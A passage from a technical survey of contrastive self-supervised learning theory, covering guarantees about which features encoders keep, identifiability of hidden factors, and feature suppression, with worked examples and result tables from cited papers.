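ε₁ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) + ε₂ = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

The proof takes two steps:

1. By definition, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between E[Y|v1] and the best prediction from both views is √ε₁.
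2. The difference between μ(v1) and E[Y|v1] is an average, over the likely second views, of differences whose typical size is √ε₂. Averaging can't make them larger, so the two distances add up to at most √ε₁ + √ε₂.

In the coloured-shapes example, the assumption weakens if view 2 keeps the colour of view 1 only some of the time. Let the label be the colour in view 1, with red as 1 and blue as −1. View 1 then determines the label exactly, so ε₁ is zero and the bound is ε₂.

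| View 2 keeps the colour | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error of μ | Value of μ for a red item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 50% (colour chosen at random) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the bound is exact and the prediction is useless. In the rows above, the bound rises quickly, but μ is positive for every red item and negative for every blue one, so a classifier that uses only the sign of μ makes no mistakes. In this idealised setting, the colour label becomes unreadable only when view 2's colour is completely random. A real encoder may lose a weak signal well before that.

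For labels between −1 and 1, ε₂ is at most 2·I(v1;Y|v2), where the information is measured in nats, so ε₂ is small when ε in Tsai's assumption is small. Tosh and colleagues give the constant as ½ instead of 2, but ½ is correct only for labels between 0 and 1. In the last row of the table, ε₂ is 1 and the information is 0.69 nats, so a constant of ½ would be too small.

The link to contrastive learning is the ratio r, which measures how much more likely a second view is given v1 than at random. Tosh and colleagues train a classifier to decide whether two views come from the same item, and the ideal classifier computes r. They represent v1 by the list of its ratios to m randomly drawn second views. Multiplying each ratio by the label predicted from its second view and averaging the products gives a value that approaches μ(v1) as m grows. This average is a linear function of the list, so a linear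 predictor on the list can do almost as well as μ.

Practitioners train encoders instead of building such lists. Tosh and colleagues prove that, when a dot product compares the outputs of two encoders and the labels are −1 and 1, the best linear predictor's squared distance from μ is at most the excess training loss times (1 + r_max)⁴. Here r_max is the largest value of r. In the shape example, r_max is 4 and the factor is 625, so an excess loss of 0.001 nats allows a squared error of 0.6. If the views share 14 bits, r_max is at least 16,384 and the factor exceeds 10¹⁶. The guarantee therefore in effect applies only to encoders that almost exactly reach the best possible loss.

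### When augmentations connect the items of a class

Two crops of one photograph of a dog resemble each other far more than two random photographs of dogs do, so the crops are not independent even once the label is known. Other theorists had assumed that they were. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaces this assumption with one about how augmentations link different items.

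They picture all possible views as points in a graph and connect two points if both can be views of the same image. Two French bulldogs may look nothing alike, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs, each sharing a view with the next, can connect them. HaoChen and colleagues make two assumptions about this graph. It has few connections between items with different labels, and it falls apart into at most m clusters, meaning that nobody could divide it into m + 1 parts without cutting many connections. They train the encoder with a variant of the contrastive loss,

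−2 E[z1·z2] + E[(z·z⁻)²]

where, as before, z⁻ is the output for a randomly drawn other item. The first term pulls the two views of an item together, and the second pushes the outputs of random items towards right angles.

We can write the graph as a table with a row and a column for every view, where each entry is the strength of the connection between two views, scaled by how common they are. Up to a constant, this loss is the squared difference between that table and the table of dot products between the encoder's outputs, scaled to match. Minimising the loss therefore compresses the graph into as many dimensions as the encoder has, which is classical spectral clustering. The compression keeps the patterns that vary little within a cluster. HaoChen and colleagues prove that if the encoder has more than m dimensions, a linear classifier on its output makes few errors, and that the number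 of labelled examples it needs grows only in proportion to the dimension.

In the shape example, with colour chosen at random in view 2, the only connections are between the red and blue versions of each shape, so the graph has four clusters. With four dimensions, each shape gets its own direction, and a linear classifier can predict any label that depends only on shape. A colour label violates the assumption about labels, since half of all connections join a red item to a blue one. The condition on dimension also matters, because with only two dimensions an encoder can reach the lowest loss by giving two of the shapes a direction each and mapping the other two to zero, which makes those two indistinguishable.

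### Why the architecture matters

The graph connects two different photographs only if augmentation can turn both into the same view. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that this rarely happens in practice, and that when it doesn't, any guarantee that ignores the encoder's architecture is vacuous.

A low contrastive loss alone can't guarantee anything about labels. If no two items share a view and all items are equally common, swapping an encoder's outputs between items, so that one item's views get the vectors that another's had, leaves the loss unchanged. This is because the loss depends on which vectors belong together, not on which item has them. Enough swaps scatter the classes at random, and if the encoder has far fewer dimensions than there are items, a linear classifier then does little better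 than guessing.

Saunshi and colleagues demonstrate this on strings of D numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends only on the first few numbers. An augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. Shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so a flexible encoder can recover the whole original string from any view. The results below include two encoders they constructed by hand and three they trained.

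| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to succeed | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed to fail | 4.939 | 50 |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Small neural network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The two constructed encoders both reach the lowest possible loss, but one gives perfect accuracy and the other does no better than chance. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and the best accuracy. A linear function can't take the sign of a number, so it can give all views of an item similar outputs only by putting little weight on the numbers that shrink.

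The redundancy assumption holds perfectly in this example, because each view contains the label. The theorem of Tosh and colleagues also holds, but it requires too many dimensions. It bounds the number of dimensions an exact encoder needs by the number of values of a hidden variable that explains all the dependence between the views. Here that variable is the original string, which has 2^D possible values, so for strings of 20 numbers the bound is about a million dimensions.

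HaoChen and Ma (2022) responded in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* by building the architecture into the theory. They show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Their theory allows encoders with far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters, which the graph theorem ruled out.

Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, do the same for InfoNCE with a finite number of negatives. Their encoder outputs d numbers, each 1 or −1 and each computed by a function from a limited family. They assume that any function in the family that divides a cluster, say the dogs, also separates at least one dog photograph from one of its own augmented copies. This can hold even when different photographs have no view in common,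 because the family may be too limited to divide the dogs any other way.

Parulekar and colleagues prove that every encoder with the lowest InfoNCE loss keeps each cluster whole and uses all 2^d possible outputs equally often, provided that the family contains such an encoder and the temperature is low enough. This holds even with a single negative. An encoder that splits the dogs therefore can't reach the lowest loss, even though splitting them pushes more negatives apart. To show that uneven use of the outputs raises the loss, they repeatedly flip a random output with probability one half and prove that each round lowers the loss until the outputs are evenly spread. If there are exactly 2^d clusters, a neural network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer on top of such an encoder can solve without error any two-class task that gives every point in a cluster the same label.

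They also prove that without their restriction, when the encoder can be any function, there are datasets on which an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still leave every classifier with an error of at least 50% on such a task.

The guarantee for cluster labels implies a loss of the distinctions within clusters. Since all members of a cluster get the same vector, no classifier can recover a dog's breed if all dogs form one cluster. If there are twice as many clusters as possible output vectors, each vector represents two clusters, and a task that requires telling those two apart fails. The theorem also depends heavily on the even spread. Without it, Parulekar and colleagues can only rule out certain encoders that divide clusters, and they need a number of negatives that grows at least as fast as 2^d, where d is the output dimension. For SimCLR's head, which has 128 dimensions,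 that is more than 10³⁸.

### Which labels can any encoder be good for?

The conditions so far are sufficient but not always necessary. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, start from the other end and ask what a representation must be like to serve every task that the augmentations leave unchanged. They treat two inputs as equivalent if augmentation can turn one into the other, and consider all tasks that give equivalent inputs the same label. A representation is ideal for linear classifiers, in the sense that classifiers trained on any number of labelled examples do as well as possible in the worst case, if and only if it meets three conditions:

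- A linear classifier can tell from the representation which equivalence class an input belongs to.
- Equivalent inputs have identical representations.
- The representations span at least K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of equivalence classes.

Embedding dimension also affects which labels a linear classifier can recover. Suppose the four shapes sit at the corners of a square in the order circle, square, oval, triangle. A linear classifier can identify each shape, but it can't separate the round shapes from the angular ones, because the two round shapes are at opposite corners. In three dimensions, the shapes can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where a plane can separate any group of corners from the rest.

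A perfect linear classifier can exist even if equivalent inputs have different representations. Identical representations ensure that researchers find it with few labelled examples, because one example then settles the label of its whole equivalence class. With K equivalence classes and n labelled examples, the worst-case expected error of an ideal representation is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. For the four shapes and eight examples, the error is 0.10.

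Whether a colour label is guaranteed to survive therefore depends entirely on the augmentations. If they change colour, a red square and a blue square are equivalent and must have the same vector, so an ideal representation can't contain colour and the theorem doesn't cover it. If the augmentations leave colour alone, the example has eight equivalence classes and the theorem covers both colour and shape. However, the representation then needs seven dimensions instead of three, and learning from it takes more labelled examples. With eight examples, the worst-case error rises from 0.10 to 0.34, even for a task that depends only on shape. This is why Dubois and colleagues recommend augmentations that are as strong as possible without changing the label, though someone who doesn't yet know the label can't follow that advice.

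Equivalence is also all-or-nothing, so it ignores how mild an augmentation is. If small changes of hue can turn red into orange and orange into yellow, then red and yellow are equivalent, and continuing the chain makes all colours equivalent. Conversely, if no two photographs in ImageNet's training set have a view in common, each forms its own class, and an ideal representation would need about 1.3 million dimensions, whereas SimCLR's h has 2,048. Dubois and colleagues don't expect practical training to reach their ideal.

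The theorem is about the representation that the later classifier uses, which in SimCLR is h. SimCLR passes both views through the projection head before comparing them, and Dubois and colleagues show that even perfect training then doesn't ensure that a linear classifier on h can solve all the covered tasks. If only one view goes through the head, the dot product uses h directly, as a linear classifier does, and perfect training does produce an ideal h. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, changes of this kind together with larger representations raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

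### Recovering the factors behind the data

Other work studies whether an encoder recovers the hidden factors that generated the data, such as an object's shape, position and colour. If it does, the representation keeps the information about every label that depends on those factors. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an encoder recovers all the content (the factors that augmentation never changes) and none of the style (the factors that augmentation may change).

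The encoder recovers the content as a block, meaning that z = g(content) for some invertible function g, which can mix the factors in any smooth way. Since g is invertible, z retains all the Shannon information about the content. But a label that depends simply on one factor may depend on z in a way that no linear classifier can capture, so linearly usable information is not guaranteed to survive.

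Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) proved a stronger form of recovery under a stronger assumption, and Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *InfoNCE*. The proof assumes that an item's hidden factors are the coordinates of a point distributed evenly over a sphere, and that its partner's factors scatter around that point equally in all directions. Every factor therefore varies, and none varies more than another. An encoder that minimises InfoNCE then recovers the factors up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). A linear classifier can undo this transformation, so it can predict any label as well from z as from the true factors.

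The proof uses InfoNCE's ideal score, log r. Under the assumption, this score is a constant plus a multiple of the dot product of the two items' true factors. An encoder that outputs the true factors therefore gets the ideal score at the right temperature. Any other encoder that does so must reproduce the same dot products, so its outputs can differ from the true factors only by a rotation or reflection.

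In both models a single process generates both views. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the content and style theorem to views of two kinds, such as photographs and captions. Each kind has its own generating process and its own private factors, which have no counterpart in the other view. Two encoders trained together still recover the shared content as a block, again if their output has as many dimensions as the content and they minimise the loss in the limit of many negatives. In simulations, the learned representation explained 95% to 100% of the variation in content and none of the variation in the private factors. It explained none of the variation in style when style was independent of everything else, but 87% to 89% when style depended on content.

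They then made pairs of images and sentences, each describing an object in a scene. The object's shape and position always appeared in both. The sentence also named the object's colour, using one of three palettes chosen at random, so the colour in the image only partly determined the word. The images had private factors such as the object's rotation and the background colour, and the sentences had five styles of phrasing.

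Encoders with fewer than about three or four output dimensions lost some of the object's shape and position. Those with just enough dimensions kept both, and those with more also kept the object's colour. Encoders of every size mostly discarded the image's private factors. A classifier could still identify the phrasing 48% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which Daunhawer and colleagues attribute to phrasing being a category, whereas their theorem requires continuous quantities. The theorem's guarantee that style is removed therefore depends on the output having no spare dimensions, because an encoder with more can keep information that the views share only loosely. In real data the number of content factors is unknown, so the output size can't be matched to it exactly. Whether captions and photographs share enough to satisfy the assumption about content is a separate problem.

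### Style as a matter of degree

Real augmentations fit neither Zimmermann's model nor the content and style model well. SimCLR's crops change an object's position a lot and its blurring changes sharpness moderately, while neither is meant to change the object's class. Rusak and colleagues give each hidden factor a concentration λ, which measures how close the partner's value stays to the original. If all the λ are equal, the result is Zimmermann's model. If some are very high and the others very low, it is close to the content and style model. Values in between are also possible, so a factor is content or style only relative to the others.

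Standard InfoNCE handles this badly because cosine similarity weights every direction of z equally, whereas the ideal score gives more weight to the steadier factors. Rusak and colleagues generated data from ten hidden factors, holding λ at 5 for five of them and varying it for the other five. Encoders trained with InfoNCE lost the more variable group almost completely, with an R² of about 0. The loss was only partial when all ten factors had different λ, evenly spaced from 5 to 50, with an average R² of 0.77.

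They also introduced a loss called AnInfoNCE, which compares outputs by a weighted distance with learned weights. They prove that it recovers the factors up to rotations among factors with equal λ. In the experiment with ten different λ, it raised the R² from 0.77 to nearly 1. The recovery guarantee therefore extends well beyond Zimmermann's assumption, but only with a loss that fits the data.

The true factors are unknown for photographs, so they instead tested whether a linear classifier on h could detect the augmentations, such as changes in brightness or hue. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

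| Dataset | Loss | Class accuracy (%) | Average accuracy at detecting augmentations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0 | 79.3 |

AnInfoNCE kept more information about what the augmentations had changed, but a linear classifier identified the object less accurately. Rusak and colleagues traced this trade-off to the augmentations by using computer-generated images whose true factors they knew. When they made the views by changing the factors directly, as the theorem assumes, AnInfoNCE raised the share of the factors' variation explained by a nonlinear predictor from 24% to 94%, and class accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used ordinary augmentations, that share rose only from 51% to 65%, and class accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. Using a single kind of augmentation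 removed the trade-off but produced poor class accuracy in most cases. On augmented digits, they found that the partner's factors didn't follow the bell-shaped distribution around the original that their theorem assumes, and could even form two separate clusters, a case that none of these theorems covers.

### Separating the factors from one another

Recovering the factors as a block does not determine which coordinate of z represents which factor. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) illustrates this with one encoder that learns a shape's horizontal and vertical position and another that learns their sum and difference. Both representations contain the same information. If the augmentations jitter the two positions independently and by equal amounts, the sum and difference also vary independently and by equal amounts, so the data don't favour either description.

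Smith designs the augmentations so that the original factors can be distinguished from mixtures of them. Each item has a recorded strength s, fixed throughout training, that controls how much its factors jitter around their true values. Suppose the horizontal variance is e^s and the vertical variance is e^(2s). For an item with s = 0, both variances are 1, and the sum and difference of the two coordinates are uncorrelated. For an item with s = 1, the variances are 2.7 and 7.4, and the sum and difference are correlated. Only the original coordinates stay uncorrelated for every item. Smith proves that if the jitter is normally distributed and no two factors respond to the strengths in the same way, each factor can be recovered up to order, scale and shift. Factors that respond identically can still be mixed with one another.

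Smith tested this on simple images of shapes, with augmentations that changed horizontal position, vertical position and size. The average correlation between each coordinate and its matching factor was 0.84 without variation in strength between items and 0.93 with moderate variation. The R² for predicting the factors from the whole vector hardly changed, going from 0.88 to 0.85. The design therefore made individual factors easier to find in z but did not add information about them, so a classifier that uses the whole vector would gain little.

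The experiment shows that an augmentation can vary a factor without removing it, if the factor stays centred on its true value. But when Smith increased the variation further, which also made the average squared jitter about seven times as large, the R² fell to 0.39. All of these augmentations targeted factors Smith knew in advance, and none of the experiments used natural photographs.

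## Can training drop features that both views share?

Suppose the augmentations leave both the shape and the colour of an object unchanged. The two views then share both features, and by the argument about sufficient representations an encoder should keep both. In practice it may learn one and almost ignore the other, which is called feature suppression. Preserving a feature during augmentation is therefore not enough to ensure that the encoder learns it.

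Ordinary photographs contain competing features. Two crops of one picture tend to have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour without recognising the object. SimCLR's colour distortion removes this shortcut, and Chen, Luo and Li point out that SimCLR learns much worse representations without it. They built three datasets with a planted competing feature of controlled strength to find out what happens when no augmentation removes such a shortcut.

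### Planted competitors

To build one dataset, researchers pasted copies of a handwritten digit at nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before applying SimCLR's augmentations, so both views contained the same digit and the same object. Increasing the number of different digit images made the digit more useful for telling photographs apart. It also raised linear-probe accuracy on the digits and sharply lowered accuracy on ImageNet's object classes. A network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet labels kept its accuracy on the object classes, so the digits were not simply hiding the objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference.

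Another dataset, mentioned earlier, places two handwritten digits on a blank canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other is between 20 and 80. The only augmentation was random cropping and resizing. After training, the encoder received one digit at a time, and a linear probe predicted the digit's identity from its output. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the small digit, in percent.

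| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy on the small digit is less than four points above that of an untrained network, and most of the drop comes between 50 and 60 pixels. Accuracy on the large digit stays at about 99%. Random cropping sometimes cuts the small digit out of a view, but that can't explain the drop, because the encoder learned the same small digit almost perfectly when the other digit was equally small. Crowding doesn't explain it either, because SimCLR reached at least 96.4% on single digits with up to 16 digits of equal size on the canvas.

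The last dataset has the most artificial competing feature, a random number that Chen, Luo and Li drew for each image. They stored it in extra channels alongside red, green and blue, with one channel per bit and the same value at every pixel. The augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views carried the same number. Adding a few bits made probe accuracy fall quickly on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits brought accuracy down to the level of an encoder that makes no use of the picture. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a stored queue of extra negatives did not prevent this. BYOL, a related method that uses no negatives, also failed to prevent it in a preliminary test.

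A variational autoencoder of the same size lost far less accuracy. It compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from that vector, and its loss covers the whole image. It is therefore still penalized for reconstructing the digit badly even if it encodes the random bits, whereas a contrastive network that encodes the bits avoids most of the penalty for ignoring the digit.

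### How ten random bits use up the loss

An encoder can remove most of the contrastive loss by reading only the random bits. With 1,024 candidates, one of them the true partner, an encoder that has learned nothing has a loss of log 1,024, or 6.93 nats. Suppose an encoder reads only the random bits and gives each possible number its own vector, far from all the others relative to the temperature. It can then confuse a negative with the true partner only if both carry the same number. With 10 bits, each negative matches with probability 1/1,024. If K negatives match, the encoder has to guess among 1 + K candidates, so its average loss is E[log(1 + K)], or about 0.57 nats.

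| Random bits read | Average number of matching negatives | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Learning to recognise the picture can lower the loss by at most the amount that remains. Without random bits, this maximum reduction is 6.93 nats. Once the encoder has learned 15 random bits, it is 0.02 nats, about 300 times less.

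Adding negatives helps only slowly, because each extra bit the encoder learns doubles the number of candidates needed for the loss to still be able to fall by the same amount. Keeping a possible reduction of 0.57 nats after 15 bits would take 32,768 candidates. After 30 bits it would take more than a billion, which Chen, Luo and Li note is more images than most datasets contain. They also tested this saturation by training encoders on images that contained only random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads the outputs apart. That part stopped improving after a few bits, at a point that varied with the batch size and temperature.

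Temperature matters because vectors are never infinitely far apart. Suppose different numbers get vectors at right angles and τ is 0.2. Each non-matching negative then adds e⁻⁵ (about 0.007) times as much to the sum as the true partner does, so a thousand of them add about 7 times as much. An encoder that recognised every picture perfectly would have a loss of 2.07, and one that read only the ten bits would have 2.18, so the remaining incentive to learn the picture is 0.11 nats instead of 0.57. This agrees with the finding that a lower temperature slightly reduced the damage on CIFAR-10, although it also lowered accuracy when there were no random bits.

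This is consistent with the theorems about sufficient representations, which describe an encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss. Such an encoder must learn the picture to remove the last 0.02 nats, but there is little reason to expect training on finite data for a finite time to get that far. The calculation also doesn't determine which feature the encoder learns first, because an encoder that started with the picture would lower its loss equally little by learning the bits. The bits come first because they are the same at every pixel and augmentation doesn't change them, which makes them very easy to read.

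### Encoders that tie at the minimum

Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible loss, even with unlimited negatives. An encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs carry no trace of it, and distinguishes a feature if its outputs for different values never overlap. Many encoders do neither. For instance, the encoder that identified the small digit 20.3% of the time did better than the 10% expected from guessing, so some trace of the digit survived.

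*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It fixes a set of target features in advance and counts any error by a linear readout in predicting any of them as suppression. By that standard, almost every real encoder suppresses something, including the one that classified the small digit with 98.7% accuracy.

Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1 makes three idealising assumptions. Each item has several independent features, each feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the one that holds z, and different items never share a view. Consider an encoder that outputs exactly one of these features, say colour, and ignores the others:

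1. Both views of an item get the same vector, so alignment is perfect.
2. Colour is spread evenly over the sphere, so the outputs are too, and the uniformity term is as low as it can be.

The colour encoder therefore reaches the minimum loss in the limit of many negatives. An encoder that outputs only shape also reaches it, for the same reasons. The loss does not favour either encoder, even though the first suppresses shape and the second suppresses colour.

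The tie arises because one feature already fills the whole output space. A feature with only a few values can't do that, since ten kinds of digit, for example, occupy only ten points on the sphere. With unlimited negatives, a low temperature and enough dimensions, learning a second ten-valued feature would lower the loss by another log 10, or 2.30 nats. Proposition 1 therefore applies to rich features, such as the exact arrangement of colours in a photograph, whereas simple features, such as a few random bits, suppress others because the number of candidates is finite.

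A similar tie appears in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026), which uses the statistics of real photographs to study simplified versions of SimCLR's crops, brightness and contrast changes, and blurring. Torralba and Weiss describe an image by the strength of its frequencies, which range from coarse patterns of light and dark to fine ones. For large images whose statistics are the same everywhere, they prove that an encoder reaches the lowest loss by measuring the strength of any set of frequencies that the blur leaves intact, as long as the set is as large as the number of output dimensions. Encoders that measure entirely different patterns can therefore reach the same loss. The proof uses a loss that equals InfoNCE when the outputs are normally distributed. Torralba and Weiss see no reason to expect an arbitrary choice of frequencies to help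 recognise objects, and they conclude that useful features require harder augmentations.

Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows how the choice of negatives can remove a feature. Suppose that in every comparison the positive pair and all the negatives have the same value of some feature, such as the background, though that value may vary between comparisons. Then every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. Minimising the loss for any given background requires the outputs to cover the whole sphere evenly, so the distribution of outputs is the same for every background and the outputs contain no information about it. Using negatives that share a feature therefore forces the encoder to use other features, but it also removes the shared one.

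### Lower loss, worse shape

Robinson and colleagues tested whether a lower loss is associated with better features on Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 computer-generated images that each have one of ten colours, shapes and textures. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders without the augmentations that alter colour, varying the temperature and the emphasis on hard negatives, meaning those that look most like the positive. They then compared each encoder's InfoNCE loss with how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from its representations. When the loss was lower, the classifier tended to predict colour better but shape and texture worse. Similarly, across seven encoders trained on photographs with pasted digits, a lower loss was associated with better prediction of the digits but worse prediction of the photographed objects.

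Part of this correlation may come from how they compared the encoders. They computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to put the numbers on one scale, which gives an advantage to encoders trained near that temperature. Training at high temperatures also favours colour. The result still shows that an encoder can have a low loss, measured in a standard way, and represent some shared features worse.

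Encoders trained at high temperatures represented colour well but shape and texture badly. At low temperatures they represented shape and texture well, at the expense of colour. Stronger emphasis on hard negatives had the same effect as a lower temperature. On the photographs with pasted digits, training at a high temperature made linear readout of the objects worse than before training. Robinson and colleagues explain the trade-off with Proposition 2. A low temperature emphasises the nearest negatives, which tend to share the features the encoder already uses, so training favours other features and weakens the ones in use. They also propose a modified loss that improved the representation of all three features at once.

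The two-digit experiment fits this account. When the large digit was 60 pixels wide, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit from 24.9% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on the large digit by about one point. Accuracy on the dominant feature fell much more on Trifeature, so the size of the trade-off evidently depends on the data.

Torralba and Weiss's theory suggests another way temperature could matter. They fix all of a network except its last linear layer and work out how the best such layer divides a fixed amount of output variance among the features the network computes. For each feature, let λ be the average squared change that augmentation causes, divided by the feature's variance. λ is 0 for a feature that augmentation never changes and 2 for one that it scrambles completely. The best layer gives variance first to the features with the lowest λ, and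 typically some features get none.

Suppose ten features come through augmentation unchanged and each has a tenth of the variance. By their formula, an eleventh feature gets any weight only if

λ < 2 − x − x², where x = τ/(0.1 + τ)

The limit is 0.47 at τ = 0.5 and 1.25 at τ = 0.1. A feature with λ = 1, which both views share only loosely, would disappear from the output at the higher temperature and remain at the lower one. This holds only for the last layer of a fixed network, but in practice training also changes the features.

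### Why training settles on the easier feature

A tie at the minimum loss does not explain why real encoders so often learn colour instead of shape. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training gets stuck. An encoder with few output dimensions has to leave some features out. Padding the outputs of the best such encoder with zeros adds many dimensions without changing any dot products, so the loss stays the same. The slope of the loss along the new dimensions is zero, so gradient descent started there does not use them. Li and colleagues prove that the padded encoder is either a saddle point or a local minimum of the larger problem. They also show that the lowest possible loss barely improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so an encoder that lacks important features can have a loss close to the minimum.

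The proof is weaker than its conclusion suggests because it assumes that the original low-dimensional solution is a strict minimum, meaning that any small change raises the loss. Rotating all the outputs together never changes the loss, so no solution with two or more dimensions is strict in this sense. When there are far more items than dimensions, the padded encoder's loss can also usually be lowered by pushing each item's vector slightly up or down along a new dimension, with the direction chosen at random for each item but shared by both its views. The two views of an item stay as close as before. Among neighbouring items, those pushed in opposite directions move apart by more than those pushed in the same direction move together, so the loss falls. The padded encoder is then a saddle point, where training can linger without being trapped. To make such a push, though, a network has to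 compute something new about each item, which means learning another feature.

Xue and colleagues attribute suppression to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. They study a linear encoder trained with HaoChen and colleagues' spectral contrastive loss. In their example of dogs and cats, the animal is the class, the coat is the subclass, and each picture has one of several irrelevant features, such as a background. When the inputs have far more dimensions than there are pictures, many encoders reach the lowest training loss. Xue and colleagues use the one with the smallest weights as a stand-in for the simplest.

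Their Theorem 5.1 ranks the features by how much they vary across the whole dataset, with one added entry of size 1 for the constant part of the output. The smallest-weight encoder with p output dimensions keeps only the p largest entries. If the class is not among them, this encoder loses it completely, even though another encoder with the same training loss keeps it.

Suppose the class has a strength of 0.8 and the subclass a strength of 1. Half the pictures have a grass or forest background, and the other half have a beach or street background. A feature's variance is its strength squared, but each background feature has half that variance because it appears in only half the pictures.

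| Entry | Backgrounds of strength 1.5 | Backgrounds of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Subclass | 1 | 1 |
| Class | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grass or forest | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| Beach or street | 1.125 | 0.5 |

With four output dimensions, the encoder loses the class if the backgrounds are strong and keeps it if they are weak. With five dimensions, it keeps everything. In simulations with gradient descent, the class direction disappeared from the trained weights once an irrelevant feature varied more than the class did. When the two varied equally, only some runs learned the class.

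A larger output does not solve the problem if the competing feature is unique to each picture. Theorem 5.4 assumes that there are so many possible backgrounds that no two pictures share one, and that augmentation leaves the background intact but slightly disturbs the class. Under these assumptions, the smallest-weight encoder loses the class whatever its output size. Xue and colleagues found a matching pattern when they added Chen, Luo and Li's random bits to handwritten digits. A larger output reduced suppression, but 15 bits still caused it. They also added a single random bit to the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Widening the network 32-fold raised accuracy from 11.7% to 38.5%, but a wider network has more capacity in every layer, so the larger output may not explain all of the gain.

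The theorems cover only linear encoders, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights in problems of this type. Simplicity bias is a plausible explanation for why encoders learn the random bits at the expense of the picture, but it has not been proven for deep networks.

### Competition in real images and sound

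The planted competitors are extreme. Random bits contain no noise, survive augmentation perfectly and are useless for any later task. Chen, Luo and Li describe many of their datasets as not fully realistic. Tests on more natural data have found signs of the same competition, though features are usually only partly lost. Most of these tests don't include an encoder trained without the competitor, so they distinguish suppression from other kinds of loss less clearly than the two-digit experiment does.

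Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in one test in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*. They joined photographs of cars and trucks to handwritten digits, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. After training, they shuffled the digits and tested whether a classifier could still tell cars from trucks. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.6% for an encoder trained on the photographs alone. The encoder had learned something about the vehicles, but less than the one trained only on photographs.

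The next experiments, on scientific and medical images, compared SimCLR with a variant that also matches the whole image to each of its channels or regions separately. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | SimCLR | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Main cell types in stained tissue | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| Subtypes of T cell in stained tissue | 55.4 | 84.7 |
| Land use in satellite images | 84.8 | 90.4 |
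| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 84.6 | 91.2 |

The most striking result comes from images of T cells, in which each channel shows a different protein. The proteins that distinguish the subtypes vary little in brightness. SimCLR did as well as the variant on the main cell types but 29 points worse on the subtypes. The variant's score shows that the images contain the subtype information and that the network can extract it. But Farndale and colleagues note that augmentation noise can mask features that vary little. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore come from information that the two views never reliably shared, and losing that information would not be suppression.

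Li and colleagues report that on photographs of faces, contrastive methods learned mostly to recognise ethnicity and partly ignored age and gender. No augmentation could remove ethnicity without harming another legitimate task. *CytoNet* (2025) reports that in images of brain tissue, the patches SimCLR rated most similar to each of four randomly chosen patches shared tissue structure and blood-vessel patterns but often came from a different brain area. Four patches are too few to measure how common this is.

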